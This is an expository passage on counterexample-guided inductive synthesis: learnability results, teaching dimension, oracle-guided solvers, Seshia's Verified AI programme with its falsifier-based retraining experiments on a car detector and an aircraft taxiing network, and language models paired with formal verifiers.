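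For each i, their family contains one infinite set Lᵢ of powers of 2, whose smallest member is 2ⁱ. It also contains every finite set of numbers of the form 2ʲ or 3·2ʲ that has at least one number of the second form. Suppose the target is {2, 12, 16, 64}, and the learner has seen 2, 16 and 64. These could all come from L₁, so it proposes L₁ and keeps only the smallest example, 2. If it then sees 12, which is 3·4, the target must be finite, and the learner needs 16 and 64, which it discarded.

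The learner can recover the earlier examples from the verifier. No language in the family contains 9, 27 or 81, so the learner can safely use them as tests. The verifier rejects {9} and {27}, since 9 and 27 are below 64, but returns nothing for {81}, so every earlier example must be below 81. The learner then submits {1}, {2}, {4} and so on through {64}. The verifier rejects {1}, {4}, {8} and {32}, which leaves 2, 16 and 64. An arbitrary verifier would also reject {81} and every higher power of 3, so the learner would never find out where to stop.

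This trick works, but the proof that arbitrary counterexamples are not enough has a gap, because it assumes that the learner has settled on L₁ and discarded its examples by the time 12 arrives. L₁ is infinite and the target is finite, so a verifier that returns arbitrary counterexamples would have rejected L₁ immediately. The learner can keep its examples until the verifier accepts a proposal. If the target is finite, there are only finitely many examples to keep. If the target is infinite, its smallest member arrives after finitely many rounds, the verifier accepts the corresponding Lᵢ, and the learner can stop storing examples. So arbitrary counterexamples are enough for this family.

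Choosing another indexed family would not repair the proof, because Jain and Kinber proved that a learner with finite memory and arbitrary counterexamples can identify every indexed family, provided it may propose languages from outside the family. The learner in the trick does this when it proposes {81}. So in Jha and Seshia's setting, the entry should read "strictly weaker". In 2014 they also left open whether some other kind of counterexample could extend the reach of CEGIS, and Jain and Kinber's theorem shows that none could for indexed families.

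A learner with unlimited memory goes through the list and proposes the first language that fits everything it has seen. Any wrong language listed before the target either contains a number outside the target, which a counterexample reveals, or lacks a member of the target, which eventually appears as a positive example.

Jain and Kinber proved in 2006 that incomparability does hold in a wider setting, for languages whose members a program can list, even if no program can decide membership. They use the same trick of drawing information from the verifier's failure to return a counterexample. Their proof that arbitrary counterexamples fail is much harder, because they have to construct, for each possible learner, a language it cannot learn.

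Later work varied what the learner can remember. *Iterative Learning from Texts and Counterexamples Using Additional Information* considers what such a learner gains from storing a few examples or knowing the largest example so far. Jain and Kinber (2012), in *Automatic Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples*, study learners that are finite automata. If their memory can grow with the length of the longest example seen, these learners can learn every class whose membership problem a finite automaton can solve.

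### Speed

Minimal counterexamples can still make learning faster. Suppose the target is either the set of numbers from 0 to some i or the set of all natural numbers. If the learner guesses all the natural numbers and the target is 0 to i, the smallest counterexample is i + 1, which reveals the target. An arbitrary counterexample might be a million when i is 5, and the learner may then revise its candidate many times as larger examples arrive. *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) shows that one change of mind is enough for this family with minimal counterexamples, while no fixed number is enough with arbitrary ones. Jha and Seshia asked instead whether minimal counterexamples reduce the number of counterexamples needed. For this family they don't, since the learner needs at most one of either kind.

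For finite classes, where CEGIS is certain to finish, Jha and Seshia show that minimizing the number of queries is NP-hard. Their proof is a reduction from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest selection of given sets that together contain every element. Suppose one input exposes wrong programs A and B, a second exposes B and C, and a third exposes only C. Two inputs, such as the first and second, are enough to eliminate all three programs. Any set cover problem can take this form, with wrong programs as the elements and inputs as the sets. The result concerns finding the smallest set of examples that eliminates every wrong candidate, which a learner doesn't need to do to succeed.

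Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns had introduced a measure of how small such a set can be. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of labelled examples that suffices to single out any of its concepts when a teacher picks them as well as possible:

TD(C) = max over c in C of (min over T of |T|)

Here T ranges over the sets of labelled examples that fit c and no other concept in C.

The threshold functions from the earlier discussion of inductive bias can be defined on the numbers 0 to 15, with any of these sixteen numbers as the threshold. Numbers at or above the threshold are positive. Two examples are again enough to teach the threshold, such as 6 labelled negative and 7 labelled positive for a threshold of 7, so the teaching dimension is 2. A learner that chooses its own membership queries needs four in the worst case, because each answer at best halves the remaining possibilities,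 and binary search achieves this. The teacher needs fewer examples only because it already knows the threshold.

CEGIS can need fewer counterexamples than the teaching dimension, although Jha and Seshia state that the teaching dimension is a lower bound. In the threshold example, suppose the target is 7 and the learner always proposes the smallest threshold that fits, starting with 0. The numbers 0 to 6 are all counterexamples to this first proposal. If the verifier returns 6, the learner proposes 7, and the verifier accepts it. The learner needed one counterexample, while the teaching dimension is 2. The verifier's acceptance supplied the missing information by ruling out the thresholds 8 to 15.

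The difference can be large, as in a class made up of the empty set and the sixteen sets that contain exactly one number from 0 to 15. To single out the empty set, a teacher must give all sixteen numbers as negative examples. A learner with a verifier proposes the empty set first, and if that is wrong, the counterexample is the one number in the correct set. The lower bound does hold when the examples alone must exclude every alternative, as with membership queries or the distinguishing-input method without a final correctness check.

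The thresholds also show that the smallest counterexample can be the worst choice. If the verifier always returns the smallest, the same learner receives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in turn, so it needs seven counterexamples instead of one. The best counterexample depends on how the learner generalises, so an engineer has to design the learner and the way the verifier chooses counterexamples together.

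None of these results bounds the running time. They count queries or changes in the learner's hypothesis, while in the program sketching experiments the solvers accounted for the running time. Jha and Seshia list learners restricted to polynomial time as an open problem.

### From the framework to a solver

Löding, Madhusudan and Neider (2015), in *Abstract Learning Frameworks for Synthesis*, developed a parallel theory of CEGIS that is closer to practice. They give three general recipes for making the loop converge. The first is to use a finite set of candidates. The second is to use an "Occam" learner, which always proposes a simplest candidate that fits the examples. If there are only finitely many programs of each size, such a learner can make only finitely many wrong proposals before it reaches a correct program, even though the whole class is infinite. If the verifier can also decide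 correctness, the loop stops rather than only converging. According to Löding and colleagues, these two recipes cover every convergence technique in the synthesis engines of the time. The third recipe was new and uses well-founded orderings, which have no infinite descending chains.

Jha and Seshia's framework describes dialogues between a learner and an oracle but has no general algorithm for conducting them. Polgreen and colleagues provided one in 2021 by giving each response a logical meaning. A response can constrain the program. For example, if the learner asks for the correct output on input 7 and the oracle returns 3, the solver adds the constraint f(7) = 3. A response can also generate an assumption about a function that only the oracle can compute.

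In one example from Polgreen and colleagues, a solver must find three primes whose product is 76. The solver treats "is prime" as an unknown function, so it might first propose 1, 1 and 76. The oracle reports that 1 is not prime, and the solver records this and tries again until it reaches a combination such as 2, 2 and 19. This procedure gives correct answers if the oracle always returns the same output for the same input. It is certain to stop if the oracle functions accept only finitely many inputs and the background theory is decidable. Polgreen and colleagues also prove that any program their synthesis algorithm returns is correct, but not that the algorithm always returns one.

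Their scheme also covers responses that are neither positive nor negative examples, such as implications. In the earlier system where x and y both become x + y, the state (−5, 1) leads to (−4, −4), so an oracle can report that any invariant containing the first state must also contain the second. The learner can satisfy this implication by including both states or by excluding the first.

A well-chosen oracle can help a solver, as the team's prototype, Delphi, shows. The table compares Delphi with CVC4, a standard solver that received the same problems written out as formulas. Each problem had a ten-minute limit.

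| Problems | Total | Solved by Delphi with oracles | Solved by CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Number puzzles | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Controllers, stability only | 112 | 104 | 16 |
| Controllers, safety | 112 | 31 | 0 |
| Programs from input-output examples | 150 | 148 | 150 |

The oracle for images compiles each candidate program, runs it on the original picture and compares the result with the target picture. If they differ, it returns constraints for only some of the wrong pixels, whereas CVC4 received a constraint for every pixel at once. In the last row, the oracle only supplied examples that the formulas already contained, and it gave no advantage.

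## How formal inductive synthesis entered the Verified AI programme

Delphi needs a specification that a formula or an oracle can express exactly, and a neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such specification. Seshia took up this harder case in July 2016, when he, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry answered a call for white papers from a workshop on safety and control for AI at Carnegie Mellon University. Their goal, which they named Verified AI, was AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements.

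### From a closing remark to a principle

In the 2016 white paper, formal inductive synthesis appears only in a closing remark on verification engines. It became much more prominent in a revision the following year. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) pair five challenges with five principles for meeting them. The challenges are modelling the environment; writing a formal specification; modelling systems that learn; building computational engines for training, testing and verification; and designing systems that are correct by construction.

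Three of these are more severe forms of obstacles Seshia named in 2012. Modelling the environment used to mean describing a processor or a component's inputs, but for a car in rush-hour traffic, engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables. Verification tools usually handle unknowns by letting the environment do anything the model does not forbid. If other drivers may do anything, an accident is nearly always possible, and the verifier produces many useless bug reports. Specifications were only incomplete in 2012, but now they may be impossible to write. The computational problems are also harder, because the verifier must handle physics, probabilities and neural networks together.

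The third challenge, modelling systems that learn, is new. In 2012 the system S was normally a program or circuit that engineers could read. A trained network can have millions of parameters and may change as new data arrives. Correct-by-construction design is the old problem of synthesis applied to systems with learned parts.

The fifth principle is to use formal inductive synthesis for this last challenge, within a design method that combines checks before and during operation. In machine learning, this means training a model that also satisfies a formal specification. Seshia and colleagues propose having a learner query an oracle, often a falsifier, and expect this approach to blend "expert human insight, inductive learning, and deductive reasoning". They cite Seshia's two articles on sciduction, whose three components are close to these. However, they offer no theorem about neural networks,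 and they consider correct-by-construction design perhaps the toughest of the five challenges.

By 2022 the three authors had kept the challenges and expanded the principles to fifteen, three for each challenge. They still described formal inductive synthesis as an emerging theory. It was now one of several ways to build a learned component, alongside training penalties that push a network to satisfy logical constraints and methods that certify its robustness to small changes in the input. In 2017 the oracle was meant to provide counterexamples showing how a learned component violated its own specification. By 2022 the counterexamples were meant to show how the component's failure made the whole system violate the system's specification. The authors also proposed a more modest use for inductive synthesis, generating the contracts that let engineers verify a large system one component at a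 time.

Seshia is also a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper led by David Dalrymple. It calls for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that certifies that an AI system meets the specification in that model. The world model and the specification correspond to E and Φ, so the obstacles of modelling and specification also apply to this proposal.

### An approximate learner and an incomplete oracle

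The solver in CEGIS fits every example or reports failure, but training a neural network guarantees neither. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce average error on the training set, so the network may still be wrong on some examples. Correcting new errors can also bring back old ones, so a counterexample no longer eliminates a wrong candidate permanently. If an error persists, engineers can't tell whether no suitable network exists or training failed to find one.

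The oracle is also weaker, since it is often a falsifier. In *Principles for Verified Learning Based CPS*, a set of slides on computer-controlled physical systems, Seshia still classes training neural networks with a falsifier as an instance of OGIS. This accurately describes the dialogue between learner and oracle, but the convergence theorems do not apply, because the falsifier may miss violations and the network may fail to learn from those it finds.

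That leaves the specification. A formal definition of "pedestrian" would have to determine which of the astronomically many possible camera images contain one. A set of labelled images gives the right answer only for those images.

### Specifying the car instead of the detector

Seshia and colleagues reply that a formal specification of the detector may be unnecessary. They would instead specify the behaviour of the whole car, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. Engineers can state this requirement without mentioning the neural network, then work back from it to the situations in which the network's errors matter.

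A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If its detector misses a pedestrian 100 metres away in one image and finds them in the next, the error doesn't make the car violate its specification, because the car still has plenty of room to stop. If the detector misses the pedestrian in every image until they are 20 metres away, the car can't stop in time and violates its specification.

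The approach works best in simulation, where the software that draws the scene has the position of every object. On a real road the car has to measure distances with its own sensors, so checking the requirement again depends on perception. The requirement is also far from complete, because a car that never moves satisfies it.

### A safe fallback at run time

Even with a system-level specification, a proof may not be feasible. Verification is undecidable in most such cases, and the environment is hard to model. Seshia and colleagues therefore believe that in many domains, such as autonomous driving, it will be "difficult, if not impossible" to synthesize AI systems that are correct by construction. In such domains they would add monitoring and recovery during operation, as in Simplex, which pairs a complex, error-prone module with a simple, formally verified backup.

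The backup has to take over early enough to avoid a collision. Suppose the car's top speed is 20 metres per second, the backup simply brakes and needs 25 metres to stop the car from that speed, and a range sensor measures the distance to a stationary obstacle every tenth of a second. The car can travel up to 2 metres between measurements, so the monitor must start the backup whenever the measured distance is below 27 metres, plus any margin the specification requires. The designers don't have to prove anything about the neural network that drives the car the rest of the time.

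The guarantee now depends on the sensor and the brakes, and on the obstacle standing still. Seshia and colleagues want designers to identify assumptions like these that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor as it runs. This goes beyond conditional soundness. Seshia had no general way to check a structure hypothesis, but a car can detect that an obstacle has started to move and leave a larger margin. In 2022 Seshia and his two co-authors acknowledged that existing methods either covered only particular classes of systems or required engineers to design the monitors and fallbacks by hand. Seshia's group has continued to work on both. *ScenicProver* (2025), on verifying systems with learned components, cites a 2022 paper on learning the conditions to monitor and a 2023 run-time assurance framework called Ulgen.

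### Retraining a car detector

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tried the learner-and-falsifier loop on squeezeDet, a neural network that finds cars in road images. They trained it on 1,500 synthetic pictures from a generator that puts one to three cars on a road background and varies the cars' positions and properties such as brightness and contrast. Because the generator places the cars, the correct labels are known. On 750 further pictures of the same kind, the network averaged 98 per cent precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 98 per cent recall (the share of cars it found).

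A picture counted as a counterexample if either figure fell below 75 per cent. With each of four search methods, the team collected 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training set and kept half for testing. The baseline was ordinary data augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing pictures. These are the results on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four methods, averaged over five experiments:

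| Training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| With ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| With counterexamples from evenly spread (Halton) sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With counterexamples from cross-entropy sampling, which adapts to earlier results | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| With random counterexamples at least a set distance apart | 76.7% | 88.2% |

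Counterexamples did better than ordinary augmentation in every comparison except recall for the cross-entropy version. But they introduced 750 new scenes, while ordinary augmentation only altered old ones. The team did not try adding 750 new pictures that weren't selected for failures, so the gain may come partly from the new scenes.

The team also used the counterexamples to help explain the network's mistakes. It recorded the features of each failure in an "error table" and found, for example, that the network tended to miss white cars driving away on forest roads. Focusing the search on such patterns produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Adding 250 pictures from this focused search worked about as well as adding 750 random counterexamples.

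Dreossi and colleagues then repeated the loop. Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They regard the growing difficulty as an informal measure of increasing assurance. It suggests that failures became rarer among the pictures the generator samples, but it gives no bound on how many remain.

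Progress was also uneven. On the test half of the first batch of counterexamples, the original network's precision was 69.6 per cent. The precision of the network that did best on the newest batch in each round was 82.0 per cent in the first round, 86.5 in the second and 83.8 in the third. These test pictures were only similar to the training counterexamples, but the training method does not prevent relapses on the training counterexamples either. Dreossi and colleagues call their method an instance of CEGIS, with the network as the program, and therefore of OGIS. It has the same loop as CEGIS, but CEGIS does not allow relapses on earlier counterexamples.

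### Retraining a taxiing aircraft

VerifAI, a toolkit from Seshia's group, searches for failures of a whole system. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used it on TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A conventional controller then steers. The test aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline, and the specification was

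◇[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5)

The cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres. The formula requires the aircraft to be within 1.5 metres of the line at some moment in the first 10 seconds and to stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run. It doesn't need to define the centreline in pixels, because the flight simulator provides the aircraft's position.

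VerifAI also measures how close a run comes to failing. For the simpler requirement that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres, the score is 1.5 minus the greatest deviation, so a run that strays 2.1 metres scores −0.6. Any negative score means a violation. A search algorithm can therefore look for conditions that lower the score, even before it finds a failure.

TaxiNet met the specification in only 55 per cent of over 4,000 random simulations with different weather, times of day and starting positions. When the team reran the failures using the true values instead of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so the network was at fault and not the controller. The network performed poorly in the early morning and where another runway crossed the test runway, and it behaved erratically on clear afternoons. The team suspected that the aircraft's own shadow caused the erratic behaviour,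 which disappeared when they switched off shadows in the simulator.

They then trained new networks on new sets of images, each the same size as the original set:

| Training images | Runs meeting the specification | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread (Halton) sample | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

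Most of the improvement came from a more varied training set that did not focus on failures. Over-representing the problem areas helped at the intersection but made the network worse on the rest of the runway. Fremont and colleagues also tried adding counterexamples to the original training set, as in the car experiment, but this worked no better than generating a larger set from scratch. They say that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

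A network retrained on counterexamples may still fail on those same counterexamples, but fresh random tests can measure its failure rate. With about 4,000 runs, the sampling error on a success rate of 82 per cent is a little over one percentage point either way, so the jump from 55 per cent is real, while the difference between 82 and 83 could be chance. The measured rate applies to the simulator and its mix of conditions, and may not hold for another runway or a real camera. It also cannot be used to predict whether the next run will succeed.

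### Language models that propose and verifiers that check

A language model is also an approximate learner, but the programs, invariants and proofs it writes often have exact specifications, so a verifier can check them without examining the model. This restores the guarantee of CEGIS, however often the model is wrong.

*PolyVer* (2025), which Seshia co-authored, applies this to systems written in several programming languages, using the kind of contracts that the Verified AI programme aimed to generate automatically. A contract states what a procedure assumes when it starts and what it guarantees when it finishes. A language model proposes the contracts, a verifier for each language checks them against the code, and failed attempts go back to the model. *PolyVer* describes this inner loop as CEGIS. A model checker then uses the contracts to verify the whole system, and an outer loop of abstraction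 refinement improves them when they are too imprecise. Given valid contracts, the tool was faster than earlier work, but this comparison excludes the search for contracts, where the language model is used. The tool also verified complete multi-language systems that earlier work could not handle.

Other researchers give the model more than a counterexample. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a language model proposes an invariant, and if the verifier rejects it, the model has to write a proof of the step that failed. A second model translates the proof into logical implications, which a program can check one by one. In the earlier system, where x and y start at 1 and both become x + y, the verifier rejects the invariant y ≥ 1. The model might then argue that x is positive because y is at least 1, and that the sum is therefore at least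 1. The first implication is false, so the model learns that its invariant must also constrain x.

In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), another Berkeley group, had language models write distributed key-value stores, which are databases spread over several machines, along with proofs that they are correct. One specification requires that a client always see its own earlier writes, however messages and failures interleave. The proof for Chapar, an earlier verified store, took its developers nine to twelve months.

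The system writes code and proof together in small steps, and the proof assistant Rocq checks each one. For a simple counter, the specification requires that a new counter read 0 and that each increment raise the reading by one. An agent might represent the count as the length of a list, prove the first property and leave the increment unfinished. Rocq accepts this partial version, and the agent then defines an increment as adding an element to the list. If an agent gets stuck, another one suggests intermediate lemmas or restarts it with a new design. A partial version that Rocq accepts can still be wrong, because Rocq accepts any unfinished lemma as a placeholder, even a false one. The final version must contain no placeholders.

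The system completed all seven specifications, in an average of 6.8 hours and at a cost of $106 each. Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, two coding agents that have since been superseded, each completed two with the same prompt and budget. On VERINA, a benchmark of smaller programs with proofs, the system solved 176 of 189 problems, while the best earlier result was 38.

Despite the name, Agarwal and colleagues cite deductive synthesis and CEGIS, not sciduction, as their inspirations. They call the agent that builds code and proofs "deductive" and the one that learns from failed strategies "inductive". In Seshia's terms both agents are inductive, since they are language models whose output may be wrong, and Rocq is the deductive engine. The design an agent is pursuing works like a structure hypothesis that the system can abandon. A bad design wastes time but can't produce a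 wrong result. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), on using language models and symbolic search to find rules in first-order logic, makes the link to Seshia's theory explicit by citing Jha and Seshia.

People still have to write the specifications. The team developed six of the seven with an expert in verification and distributed systems. The system checks each finished proof for trivial results. For example, a store that never answered a read would satisfy a requirement never to return an outdated value.
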